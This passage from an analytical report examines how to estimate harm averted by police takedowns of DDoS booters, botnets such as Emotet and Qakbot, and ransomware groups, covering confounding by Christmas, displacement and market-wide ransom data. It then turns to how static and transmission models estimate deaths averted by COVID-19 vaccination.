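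The 95 percent interval for the coefficient runs from −0.972 to −0.026, which corresponds to between 62 and 3 percent fewer attacks, or about 246,000 to 4,000 attacks averted. The interval excludes zero, so the fall in attacks is statistically significant, but the number averted is much less certain, because the top of its range is about 60 times the bottom.

Even this range leaves out some of the uncertainty. Vu and colleagues chose the start and end of each effect partly by testing which dates fitted the counts best, which is close to a practice Lopez Bernal and colleagues discourage. Fitting the dates around a dip tends to make the effect look larger and more certain than it is. HOPSCOTCH counts also rose above their old level after the six weeks, so some customers may only have postponed attacks that the 97,000 figure counts as averted.

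The same calculation for the other datasets, with six weeks for each, gives very different totals.

| Series | Weekly attacks before and after | Simple fall | Modelled fall (95% interval) | Attacks averted in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% (3% to 62%) | 97,000 |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% (13% to 63%) | 182,000 |
| Netscout, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% (4% to 26%) | 79,000 |
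| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | 20% | 1% (8% fall to 6% rise) | 14,000 |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% (5% to 20%) | 40 million |

UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet. Reflection attacks mostly use UDP, which doesn't require a connection before data is sent, so a takedown of booters should mainly reduce UDP attacks. But TCP attacks also fell by 20 percent in the same weeks. Subtraction would give 360,000 TCP attacks averted by the takedown. In the model, trend and season account for almost all of that fall, and the estimate of 14,000 attacks averted is indistinguishable from zero. For the UDP attacks Netscout recorded, subtraction gives 180,000 averted, more than twice the model's estimate.

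The booters' own totals imply about 400 times as many averted attacks as HOPSCOTCH does. Honeypots miss some attacks. Collier and colleagues found that the Cambridge honeypots had recorded 33 percent of the attacks in leaked records from Webstresser, a large booter. Coverage that low would explain a threefold gap, but not a 400-fold one. The booters may inflate their totals, or they may count many attacks where a honeypot records one. Percentages are therefore safer to compare than counts, and adding the datasets together would count some attacks more than once.

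Datasets in this field often disagree. In *The Age of DDoScovery*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) compared ten datasets over four years and found more differences than similarities. They also found no lasting downward trend in reflection attacks after recent large takedowns, which fits the six-week limit.

None of the four datasets shows a significant effect from the May 2023 seizures. The honeypot estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful reduction. HOPSCOTCH's interval, for example, runs from 27 percent fewer attacks to 121 percent more. The intervals for Netscout's UDP figures and the booters' totals exclude a fall of much more than 10 percent. The seizures therefore probably did little to reduce attacks, though only these last two datasets support that conclusion.

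### The Christmas problem

Police often seize booters just before Christmas because they expect more attacks during the school holidays. This timing makes a takedown's effect harder to measure, since attacks may change at Christmas for other reasons. To check for this, Vu and colleagues added a term to their model for the same weeks of the previous winter, when there was no comparable takedown.

| Series | December 2022, with takedown | December 2021, without takedown |
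|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH | 39% fall | 37% fall |
| AmpPot | 43% fall | 24% rise (not significant) |
| Netscout, UDP | 16% fall | 18% fall |
| Netscout, TCP | 1% fall (not significant) | 20% fall |
| Booters' own totals | 13% fall | 9% fall (not significant) |

HOPSCOTCH attacks fell almost as much in 2021 as in 2022, and Netscout's UDP attacks fell slightly more in 2021. If the 2021 dip was normal for Christmas, the 2021 coefficient should be subtracted from the 2022 one. For HOPSCOTCH, this leaves a fall of 4 percent and reduces the estimate of averted attacks from 97,000 to about 6,000. The same correction increases AmpPot's fall from 43 to 54 percent. One earlier Christmas is too little data to show which correction is closer to the truth.

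The model's monthly adjustments are supposed to account for this, but two years of data contain only two Christmases, and the model has a separate term for each. That leaves few weeks for estimating how many attacks to expect at an ordinary Christmas.

Vu and colleagues still think the takedown probably contributed to the fall. They point out that only the 2022 fall was significant in all four datasets, and that the UDP attacks recorded by Netscout reached their lowest level at that time. They describe the measured drop as an "upper bound" because it combines the takedown's effect with that of everything else that happened at the time.

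The low level in Netscout's data is weak evidence, because reflection attacks were already declining. Network operators had been working since 2021 to stop customers from sending traffic under forged addresses. Hiesgen and colleagues note that Netscout reported 17 percent fewer reflection attacks in 2022 than in 2021 and credited that effort. The agreement between datasets is more persuasive, although the two winters look clearly different in the expected direction only in AmpPot.

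The 2018 seizures raise the same problem. Collier and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −0.393, or 32 percent fewer attacks for ten weeks, with an interval of 27 to 37 percent. Their data covered three Christmases, but each fell within a period that the model attributed to some intervention:

- 2016: the closure in October of the booter section of HackForums, a hacking forum, with an effect lasting 13 weeks.
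- 2017: the sentencing on December 19 of a 19-year-old for offences connected with the booter vDOS, with an effect lasting three weeks.
- 2018: the FBI seizures on December 19.

The data therefore included no Christmas without an intervention, so the model could not separate an intervention's effect from the usual holiday change in attacks. It estimates a 24 percent drop associated with the vDOS sentencing, but a holiday lull is at least as plausible an explanation as the sentencing of one teenager. The researchers also added intervention terms wherever attacks dropped well below the model's prediction and then matched those periods to events, a method that will tend to find an event for almost any dip.

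There is better evidence that the 2018 fall was real. Attacks on the United States fell by 49 percent and attacks on the United Kingdom by 27 percent, but attacks on France barely changed. A Christmas lull should have appeared in France too, whereas a takedown of mainly English-language booters might not have affected attacks there, because French customers have a large French-language market. Police also took down Webstresser in April 2018, long after Christmas, and attacks worldwide then fell by 21 percent for three weeks. But they more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

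The police expect attacks to rise around Christmas, whereas Vu and colleagues write that declines are quite common then. If attacks normally rise, a simple before-and-after comparison understates the effect of a takedown at that time of year. Collier and colleagues found a larger effect from the 2018 seizures than Kopp and colleagues, who compared only the 30 or 40 days on either side, and they suggest that this kind of error may explain the difference.

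### Comparing one country with another

Comparing countries can separate an intervention's effect from that of Christmas, which also occurs in countries without the intervention. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. Only people in the UK who searched for booter-related terms saw them. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

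Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the United States. During 2017, the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, the UK slope fell by 3.3 to −0.1, almost flat, while the American slope rose by 1.5 to 6.8. If the UK slope would otherwise have risen by the same amount as the American one, the campaign lowered it by 4.8, rather than the 3.3 that the UK figures alone suggest. This method is called difference-in-differences.

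The comparison is valid only if attacks on the UK and the US would have changed in the same way without the campaign. That is plausible, because British and American customers often use the same online communities and attacks on the two countries had previously risen and fallen together. Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland also kept growing until the Webstresser takedown, so the UK's trend was unusual.

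The comparison can't separate the effect of the advertisements from that of anything else that happened only in the UK. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) point out in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that NCA officers were also visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops. The sentencing in the British vDOS case took place just before the campaign began. The flattening is good evidence that something in Britain worked, but weaker evidence that the advertisements did.

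Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns, which ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They used the same source of honeypot data and compared each country with three or four others that had no campaign. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal and rose by 30 percent during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five results were not significant. A police warning is unlikely to have caused 30 percent more attacks, so the Dutch result is probably due to chance or some other event. The Portuguese result deserves the same suspicion, even though it is what the police wanted.

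A national campaign may also have an effect too small to detect. In data from one booter, only 48 percent of the attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country. If Dutch advertisements prevented a quarter of these domestic attacks, total attacks on the country would fall by 12 percent, which is smaller than several of the statistically insignificant changes in the study.

Comparing countries is much harder for a global takedown, which leaves few places unaffected. The interventions that Collier and colleagues studied had no visible effect on attacks against China, but those attacks had never followed the same pattern as attacks elsewhere, so we can't use them to estimate what would have happened in Europe or America without the interventions. France in 2018 came closest to being a useful comparison country, which is one where attacks normally rise and fall with those elsewhere but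 customers use different booters.

### From attacks to losses

For most botnets, there is no weekly count of attacks. Honeypots, which are decoy servers, can record DDoS attacks because attackers find them while searching for servers to misuse. Ransomware runs inside the victim's own network, where a honeypot can't record it.

There may also be too few known victims for a time series. Gootloader has had 44 known American ransomware victims since 2018, or about one every two and a half months. At that rate, there would be roughly a one-in-twelve chance of six months without a new victim even if the takedown had no effect. An analyst would have to wait most of a year for even modest evidence of an effect, and by then the criminals might have changed their methods.

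Even a good count of averted attacks must still be converted into an estimate of averted harm, because a count gives every attack the same weight. Booter attacks typically last five to ten minutes, and many of them disconnect someone from an online game. Greig reports that a large DDoS attack in August 2026 disrupted Norwegian government services for more than a day. *Estimating the Societal Cost of DDoS Attacks* (Álvarez, 2025) argues that the usual assessments overlook coordinated campaigns, which can tie up responders and put pressure on a whole country even when no single attack does much damage.

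The timing of a takedown also matters. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper by the researchers behind the 2022 study, argues that even a short disruption is valuable if it covers Christmas or the school holidays, when attacks are more frequent. An attack averted in those weeks may also spare more people than one averted in February, but the honeypots record only the attack, not how many people it affects.

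HOPSCOTCH's 97,000 averted attacks would be worth $970,000 if the average attack cost its victims $10, and $97 million if it cost $1,000. The attacks a takedown averts may also be less harmful than average. The customers who give up when a website disappears are probably the casual ones, while those who want to shut down a government service have more reason to look for another way to attack.

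## Subtracting return and replacement: Emotet and Qakbot

A weekly count of all DDoS attacks includes attacks that customers launch from another site after police seize their usual one. Without such a count, analysts start from the harm a single botnet did. They then have to subtract the harm it does after its operators bring it back and the harm its customers do by other means while it is gone. Criminologists call it displacement when harm moves to another tool, group, place or time.

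### From a gross estimate to a net one

A gross estimate multiplies the run rate by the number of months the effect lasts. A net estimate also removes the displaced share:

net averted harm = run rate × months of effect × (1 − share displaced)

Qakbot's victims paid $58 million in ransoms over 19 months, or about $3 million a month. The takedown averted about $3 million in ransoms if it stopped Qakbot for three months and the gangs that used Qakbot still did 70 percent of the harm by other means. It averted about $26 million if the effect lasted twelve months and the gangs did 30 percent of the harm by other means.

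| Months of effect | Gross estimate | 70% displaced | 50% displaced | 30% displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9 million | $3 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| 6 | $18 million | $5 million | $9 million | $13 million |
| 12 | $37 million | $11 million | $18 million | $26 million |

These durations and shares are assumptions, chosen to show how much they affect the net figure. With the same run rate in every cell, the largest net figure is about nine times the smallest.

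The displaced share is a share of harm, not of criminals. If half of Qakbot's customers gave up but the other half found a loader that got them into larger companies, the share could still be 100 percent or more. A share above 100 percent would mean the takedown had increased harm overall.

Criminals also need time to find a replacement, which a single percentage doesn't show. Suppose the share of Qakbot's harm that they replace rises steadily from zero on the day of the takedown to 100 percent six months later. The average share over those six months is 50 percent, and the takedown averts about $9 million.

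Analysts can also subtract displacement twice. The six-week effect of the booter seizures came from counts of attacks by all booters, so it already accounts for customers who switched sites. Multiplying it by (1 − share displaced) would subtract their attacks again. The correction is appropriate only for a duration that describes one botnet, such as the number of months its servers stay inactive.

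### Emotet's ten months offline

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that stole bank logins and grew into a loader that ransomware gangs and other criminals paid to use. Police in several countries took over its servers on January 26, 2021, and announced the operation the next day, according to Intel 471's *Emotet takedown is not like the Trickbot takedown* (2021). VMware's *Death of Emotet* reports that the botnet controlled more than a million computers at the time, and that some assessments put the losses it had caused at over $2 billion.

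On April 25, the police used the servers they now controlled to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines. This left the operators with nothing to reconnect to, but in mid-November they returned with help from the gang behind another botnet, TrickBot. The gang began installing a new version of Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

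Emotet was therefore offline for almost ten months. Losses of $2 billion over about seven years come to roughly $24 million a month, which gives a gross estimate of about $240 million. If 30 to 70 percent of the harm moved elsewhere, the net figure is $72 million to $168 million.

Nobody could have made this estimate in January 2021. Arete's *Good Europol Hunting*, a security company's assessment written soon after the takedown, predicted a disruption of at least five to six weeks. Its analysts had good reason to expect a slow recovery, because Emotet's infected machines lacked the fallback channel for finding new servers that had let TrickBot survive a Microsoft-led takedown in October 2020. But a gross estimate based on Arete's minimum would have been only about $30 million, an eighth of the figure for ten months.

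TrickBot's recovery also limited the benefit of the Emotet operation, because Emotet returned through TrickBot. A more thorough takedown of TrickBot in October 2020 might have kept Emotet offline for longer. An analyst who valued the TrickBot operation only by TrickBot's later activity would miss this effect.

The run rate is less certain than the duration. VMware's sensors recorded a dramatic decline in contact between infected machines and Emotet's servers, and the company concluded that its results clearly demonstrated that takedowns are effective. But VMware also noted that activity had been falling since the first week of January, about three weeks before the police acted. An analyst who compared December with February, or who dated the takedown only to "January 2021" and counted the whole month as after it, would credit the police with a decline that had started without them.

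The early drop may have been an ordinary lull. Emotet's operators worked in waves, often with inactive periods between them, according to a study by Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues (2023). A lull affects an estimate over a short period much more than one over a long period. If Emotet had been about to go quiet for six weeks anyway, a six-week disruption would have averted almost nothing. Over ten months, the operators would probably have started another wave. The $24 million a month is a safer counterfactual than the level in any one busy month because it is a seven-year average that includes the quiet periods.

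The end of the effect is also hard to date. When Emotet came back in November, the researchers tracking it told The Record that the new botnet didn't seem very large and was not yet sending spam. Some of the benefit must have continued after the tenth month, so a calculation that stops there leaves it out.

Evidence on displacement appeared within weeks. Emotet had been a major threat to VMware's financial-sector customers in the last two weeks of January. By the first two weeks of February, Agent Tesla and Formbook, two programs that spy on infected computers, had become more prevalent. Criminals may have already switched to them. But VMware was comparing lists of the five most common threats, and when the top program drops off such a list, the others move up even if their own numbers stay the same. A count of infections by each program would be more useful. It would also help to know whether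 ransomware gangs were using Agent Tesla and Formbook to get into networks, since a gang that has lost its loader needs new access more than it needs to record keystrokes.

Six months after the takedown, Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, reported that other criminals were using a technique Emotet had made popular, replying within a victim's existing email conversations. People are more likely to open an attachment that seems to come from someone they are already writing to. Harm done this way by another gang is displacement if the gang has taken over Emotet's customers, but if the gang would have adopted the technique anyway, the harm belongs in the counterfactual and should not reduce the estimate.

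### Qakbot, Pikabot and shared credit

Qakbot's absence was shorter. ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown* reports that a new campaign to spread it began about three months after the August 2023 takedown. The three-month row in the table uses that date, which is a pessimistic reading because the campaign shows only that somebody was using Qakbot again. Its customers may not have been collecting $3 million a month again by then.

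Qakbot was still active enough in May 2025, 21 months after the takedown, for police to act against it again. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists it among seven kinds of malware that the authorities neutralised that month, along with some 300 servers and 650 domains. The list also includes TrickBot, which was first taken down more than four years earlier.

Some of Qakbot's distributors moved to Pikabot, another loader, rather than wait for Qakbot to return. Police took down Pikabot in the May 2024 round of Operation Endgame. ITPro's *It's been a bad week for ransomware operators* describes that round as the largest international action ever taken against botnets.

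The Pikabot takedown complicates the estimate for Qakbot. Suppose the distributors did 70 percent of Qakbot's former harm through Pikabot for nine months, until police took it down, and then found no replacement for another three months. The Qakbot takedown then averted about $8 million in the first nine months. In the last three, victims were spared the full $9 million, but about $6 million of that depended on both takedowns, because the distributors would have used whichever botnet was still running.

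There is no way to calculate which of the two operations should be credited with the $6 million. An agency that evaluates them together can count it once without assigning it to either. If each team includes it in its own report, the combined total will be too high.

Several kinds of data would narrow the range for Qakbot. Companies that respond to ransomware attacks often work out how the intruders got in. If they published monthly counts of cases that began with Qakbot, Pikabot or something else, analysts could see how quickly one replaced another. The FBI's evidence identifies some of the gangs that paid Qakbot's administrators, and investigators can trace cryptocurrency payments to those gangs. If their combined income fell by a third in the autumn of 2023 while other gangs' income held steady, a displaced share of about 70 percent would be plausible, provided most of their earlier income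 had come through Qakbot.

Even these records could miss some displacement. Symantec's *Ransomware 2025* (2025) notes that botnets were the main route for ransomware for several years, and that attackers have adapted their tactics quickly. A gang that lost Qakbot could instead buy stolen passwords or exploit a flaw in a company's software. An analyst who looked only for another loader would then wrongly count the harm as averted.

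### StealC and the second takedown

Police had to repeat the work much sooner with StealC, malware that steals passwords. In June 2026, European authorities and Microsoft dismantled hundreds of servers and domains linked to StealC and other malware. Less than five months later, police took down more than 100 StealC servers (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). Investigators had traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting provider (one that tolerates criminal customers). The FBI had seized Virtualine in October, so StealC was probably running there within about four months of the first takedown.

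An agency that assumed a year of effect for each operation would claim 24 months of averted harm in 17 months. The estimate for the June takedown has to stop when the operators rebuild. The estimate for the November takedown should include only the harm the rebuilt network would have done, which may be less than the original did.

The number of stolen credentials could show how much smaller the second network was. Police recovered 27 million in June (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). In November they found 6.4 million, from more than 40,000 victims of StealC and two other kinds of malware. The second figure is a rough measure of what the first takedown failed to prevent only if the criminals stole most of those credentials after June. Investigators could settle this by publishing the dates of the thefts.

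The June operation could still have been useful even though StealC returned quickly. Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, said that anyone who rebuilds after a police action leaves new leads. If the June operation made the November one cheaper or faster, that saving is part of the June operation's benefit. But police made no arrests and seized no cryptocurrency in November, so the people who rebuilt StealC once could try again.

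### How often ransomware groups stop

Individual cases can't show how often criminals return, because analysts tend to write about the most famous ones. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024), Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues tried to collect every case using leak pages, the websites where ransomware groups name victims and publish stolen data, usually after negotiations fail. Their data cover 12,250 victims of 134 groups between December 2019 and March 4, 2024.

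The researchers then searched for arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency freezes, releases of decryption tools and takedowns of leak pages, and found 29 interventions. In 12 of these, the group had already stopped or changed its name, so the intervention can't have been the cause. The United States, for example, sanctioned people connected with Conti at least half a year after the group had closed.

In the other 17 cases the group was still active. It then stopped in seven cases, continued in eight, and rebranded under a new name in two. Meurs and colleagues conclude that displacement was limited. This was more encouraging than what they heard in interviews with 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts, nine of whom expected the takedown of a leak page to be mainly symbolic.

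The 17 cases are interventions, and some targeted the same group. LockBit and Cl0p each appear twice among those that continued. Egregor seems to account for two of the seven that stopped, because police arrested some of its affiliates on February 10, 2021 and took down its leak page six days later.

Meurs and colleagues tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero, and found that it was. But some groups would have stopped without intervention. Five announced their own closure during the study, and some gangs fake their own arrests to keep their affiliates' share of the profits. A better test would compare the seven groups that stopped with the number that would have stopped around the same time anyway.

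The paper contains enough information for a rough version of that test, and the interventions probably did end several groups early. The leak pages of groups that faced arrests stayed up for 636 days on average. If groups closed at random at that rate, about 5 percent would close in any given month, or fewer than one in 17. The paper also cites an average lifespan of only 70 days for ransomware strains in 2022. At that rate, about 35 percent would close in a given month, or six out of 17, and seven would be unremarkable. This comparison is less fair because the groups that police pursue last much longer.

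There is less evidence that the surviving groups shrank. Meurs and colleagues write that these groups typically had fewer victims after an intervention, and Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* repeats the claim in its account of Meurs's doctoral research. But the difference they report is not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The comparison also uses total victims before and after each intervention, without adjusting for the length of each period.

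| Group and intervention | Victims before | Victims after | Time left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit, takedown with arrests and decryption tool, February 2024 | 1,574 | 19 | About two weeks |
| Black Basta, decryption tool, December 2023 | 382 | 42 | Nine weeks |
| LockBit, arrest of an affiliate, June 2023 | 902 | 691 | Almost nine months |
| Cl0p, arrests, June 2021 | 66 | 464 | 33 months |

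The largest falls are in the cases with the least data after the intervention. LockBit's victim total is 99 percent lower after the February 2024 takedown, largely because the data end about two weeks later. The group listed 672 victims between the arrest in June 2023 and the takedown, or about 2.7 a day, and about 1.4 a day in the last two weeks of the data. The daily rate therefore fell by roughly half after the takedown, but two weeks is too short to show whether the fall lasted.

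Leak pages are also an imperfect measure of harm. They mostly list victims who have not paid, so if an intervention leads more victims to refuse payment, the number of victims listed can rise while the gang's income falls. Taking down a leak page can interrupt the count even if the attacks continue.

Another problem is that groups with many victims, and groups that attacked many large companies, were more likely to face an intervention. Suppose a gang's total varies at random from year to year around an average of 500 victims. If police choose it after a year with 800, they should expect about 500 the next year, a fall of 38 percent, even if they do nothing. A large group may also be closer to its end, because fame attracts rivals and journalists and leads to quarrels over money. The best comparison would be with groups of the same size and age that the police left alone, but the police left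 very few of the largest groups alone.

### When the group stops but its members don't

Attacks recovered within about six weeks of the booter seizures, which seems to contradict this evidence of limited displacement. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Meurs and colleagues measured how often the targeted group stopped, which happened in 41 percent of ransomware cases. The booter operation would have looked like a success by that measure, since about 48 percent of the booters that lost domains in December 2022 never returned. The total number of attacks recovered anyway because customers used other sites.

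Ransomware affiliates can do the same. Meurs and colleagues looked for groups that continued under their own name or a new one, so their method can't detect an affiliate who leaves a defunct group and joins a competitor. SC Media reports that Qilin, which had few victims early on, began to list more after police disrupted BlackCat. The number it listed almost doubled in February 2024, when police took down LockBit. The timing fits displacement, although a growing group might have attracted affiliates anyway.

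RansomHub, the largest ransomware operation when it disappeared almost overnight in 2025, is a clearer example of replacement. Broadcom's *Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that attacks fell only briefly, because RansomHub's affiliates quickly moved to Qilin, Akira and DragonForce. An estimate that counted all of RansomHub's former attacks as averted would soon have been almost entirely wrong.

There are still reasons to expect ransomware to recover more slowly than DDoS attacks. A booter's customer needs only a few dollars and another website. A ransomware affiliate has to find a group that will accept them and that they trust to pay them their share of each ransom. Meurs and colleagues cite a study of 220 drug sellers who moved to a new market after police closed their old one. Most started with a new identity and had to rebuild their reputation, so the move set back even those who stayed in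 business. It is uncertain how much moving sets back ransomware affiliates, and RansomHub's affiliates seem to have moved easily.

### Grading an intervention on four dimensions

Because many of these inputs are uncertain, some researchers prefer to grade interventions rather than estimate a dollar figure. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose four dimensions in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*: severity, scope, longevity and reversibility, and signalling value. The report, a joint project of the research organisation Virtual Routes and RUSI, separates effects on one criminal group from effects on the wider criminal market. It applies the framework to operations against REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit, and finds that operations with different designs have different patterns of impact.

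The table below is not Smeets and colleagues' own assessment. It sorts the evidence on Emotet and Hive under their four headings.

| Dimension | Emotet | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Operators lost their servers and then their infected machines | Gang lost its servers after the FBI had spent months giving victims keys |
| Scope | Several gangs lost a shared loader | One gang and its affiliates |
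| Longevity and reversibility | Almost ten months offline, then a small return | No further victims under the Hive name |
| Signalling value | Arrests in Ukraine | Criminals learned that the FBI had been watching from inside |

The Hive takedown lasted longer, but that depends on what counts as Hive's return. About nine months after the takedown, Hunters International appeared to be using Hive's malware. Hive's operators said they had sold it, and Meurs and colleagues accepted that these were two different groups. For victims, it makes little difference whether their attackers inherited the malware or bought it. If Hunters International could not have operated without it, some of its attacks are harm displaced from Hive.

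Three of the dimensions correspond roughly to parts of the formula. Severity affects how much of the run rate disappears, longevity sets the number of months, and scope helps determine how easily criminals can go elsewhere. Signalling has no term in the formula, although it could be valuable if it frightens criminals whom the police did not target.

To measure part of this, RUSI's *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring* recommends tracking a gang's reputation in stages: first the mood in its group chats just after an operation, then disputes among its members, and finally whether victims and other criminals still trust it. The idea draws on the LockBit operation, where the police judged their impact partly by the damage to the gang's reputation.

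Damage to a gang's reputation is good evidence that an operation severely disrupted the gang, but poor evidence that it reduced harm overall. The damage can avert harm directly, because victims who doubt that the gang will restore their files have less reason to pay. But it also gives affiliates a reason to leave for a competitor. SC Media reports that after the BlackCat and LockBit operations, affiliates lost trust in the largest gangs and many new groups appeared.

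Grades help compare operations and make it harder to confuse publicity with impact, but they can't show whether an operation was worth its cost.

### One group and the whole market

Total ransomware payments should in principle account for displacement between groups, because they include payments to every gang. Police shut down Hive in January 2023 and Qakbot that August. Victims still paid a record total of more than $1 billion that year, according to Security Magazine's *Countering ransomware*.

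This doesn't show that the two operations failed, because payments might have been higher still without them. Qakbot was also too small a part of the market for the takedown's effect to be visible in the total, even if it had averted every ransom linked to Qakbot with no displacement. At $3 million a month, those ransoms were less than 4 percent of the 2023 monthly average of at least $83 million. Chainalysis corrected its total for 2022 by $110 million, about three times Qakbot's ransoms for a full year.

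A larger shift came in 2024, when police took down LockBit. *Ransomware Ecosystem*, an unsigned online compilation, gives a Chainalysis figure of $813 million for payments that year, which is at least 19 percent less than in 2023. The Record reported that payments dropped again in 2025, while the number of attacks reached a record. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) found that ransomware activity had since risen to new highs.

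Payments seem to have fallen mainly because fewer victims pay. If takedowns had caused the fall by removing attackers, attacks should have fallen too, but they reached record numbers. Google Cloud attributes the decline in ransomware profits to several factors, including better security and companies' greater ability to recover. It also notes that LockBit, ALPHV (also called BlackCat) and RansomHub disappeared or were badly weakened while Qilin and Akira grew.

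Cl0p's history supports this explanation. The gang steals data from many companies at once through a flaw in software they all use, then threatens to publish it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021, when many companies saw payment as a practical way to resolve the problem. Cl0p was still running such campaigns in late 2025, but the tactic had become much less effective, and police action against other gangs does little to explain that decline.

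Takedowns may still have contributed. The consultancy S-RM (2025) suggests that the LockBit operation and others like it may be reducing the gangs' revenues. An affiliate who has just joined a new group may be less practised at negotiating, and victims may trust an unfamiliar name less. To separate this effect from the general decline, an analyst could compare how often victims paid groups that had just taken in LockBit's affiliates with how often they paid long-established groups in the same months.

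Ransom payments don't include the cost of rebuilding systems, so victims can lose more overall in a year with more attacks and lower payments. Assuming that all ransomware losses fell in proportion to payments would count recovery costs as averted when companies still had to bear them.

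## How deaths averted by vaccination are modelled

Epidemiologists have much better data than people who study ransomware. Governments count deaths and vaccine doses, and clinical trials have measured how well vaccines work. Even so, published estimates of the deaths that COVID-19 vaccines averted worldwide by late 2021 range from less than 1 million to almost 20 million. The estimates differ so much because researchers have to model a world without vaccines and do so in different ways.

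A static model multiplies a few numbers. A transmission model simulates the epidemic, so it can also count people who avoided infection because those around them were vaccinated.

### Multiplying four numbers

The formula for a static model is:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × chance of infection without the vaccine × infection fatality rate × vaccine effectiveness

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. Vaccine effectiveness here means the share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents.

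Suppose a country vaccinates 100,000 people over 70. Without the vaccine, 20 percent of them (20,000 people) would catch the virus. At a fatality rate of 1.8 percent, 360 would die. If the vaccine is 75 percent effective, it averts 270 of those deaths.

These inputs come from *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024). The study uses a fatality rate of 0.002 percent for people in their twenties. The same 100,000 vaccinations would avert 0.3 deaths in that group. Analysts therefore calculate each age group separately and add up the results.

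A static model is easy to check, but the analyst has to supply the chance of infection without vaccination, a quantity nobody observed. The formula also omits the protection vaccination gives to unvaccinated people.

### Simulating the epidemic

A transmission model tracks how many people are susceptible, infected or immune each day, and calculates new infections from how often susceptible people meet infected ones. Vaccinating one person can therefore prevent infections in several others.

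A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people with no immunity, each infected person would infect two others. In a standard epidemic model, the share of people who eventually catch the virus, *z*, satisfies this equation:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Here *R* is the number of people each case would infect if everyone were susceptible. If *R* is 2, about 80 percent of the town catches the virus. If the town first gives 40,000 people a vaccine that blocks infection completely, each early case infects only 1.2 others, and about 31 percent of the unvaccinated catch the virus.

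| | Infections without vaccine | Infections with vaccine | Infections averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 vaccinated people | 31,900 | 0 | 31,900 |
| 60,000 unvaccinated people | 47,800 | 18,800 | 29,000 |
| Whole town | 79,700 | 18,800 | 60,900 |

A static model would count only the first row. If 1 percent of infected people die, it would estimate 319 deaths averted, while the transmission model would estimate 609. The indirect share of the benefit was probably smaller for COVID-19 vaccines than in this town, because the vaccines blocked infection only partly and countries gave them first to older people, who had the most to gain directly.

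### Removing the vaccines from the model

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) gives the most cited global estimate. It covers 185 countries and territories from December 8, 2020, when the first person outside a trial received a vaccine, to December 8, 2021. The researchers left out China because its large population would have had too much influence on the total.

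For each country, they worked in five steps:

1. They built a simulated population with the country's age structure, contact patterns and hospital capacity.
2. They added vaccinations at the rate the country reported, starting with the people at highest risk and moving down by age.
3. They adjusted the rate of transmission over time until the simulated deaths matched the recorded ones.
4. They ran the epidemic again with the same transmission rates but no vaccines.
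5. They subtracted the deaths in the run with vaccines from the deaths in the run without them.

The third step lets the researchers estimate the effect of lockdowns and caution without modelling them directly. If deaths fell faster than immunity could explain, people must have been spreading the virus less.

Using officially reported deaths, Watson and colleagues estimated that 18.1 million people would have died of COVID-19 that year without vaccines, and that vaccination averted 14.4 million of those deaths. The 95 percent credible interval for deaths averted is 13.7 million to 15.9 million, which means the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the model is right.

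Many countries record only some of their deaths, so the researchers also fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. For countries without such data, the researchers used estimates from *The Economist*. This version gives 19.8 million deaths averted (interval 19.1 million to 20.4 million), out of 31.4 million that would have occurred without vaccination. Vaccinated people's own protection prevented about 79 percent of the averted deaths, and reduced transmission prevented the rest.

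The two intervals don't overlap, although the same team used the same model for the same year. Each covers uncertainty about transmission rates and vaccine effectiveness, but not about whether the death data are right. The choice of data matters most in the poorest countries, where the estimate rises from about 20,000 deaths averted to about 180,000.

In Iraq and Sudan, the model could not reproduce the estimated number of excess deaths in recent waves because it had run out of people who could still catch the virus. Either the estimates were too high, some of those deaths had other causes, or the virus was deadlier there than the researchers assumed.

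### The same behaviour without vaccines

Watson and colleagues kept transmission rates the same in both runs, and so assumed that governments and the public would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Britain, for example, lifted its restrictions in 2021 because most adults had been vaccinated. In the run without vaccines, it still lifts them, and the Delta variant spreads through a population with much less immunity.

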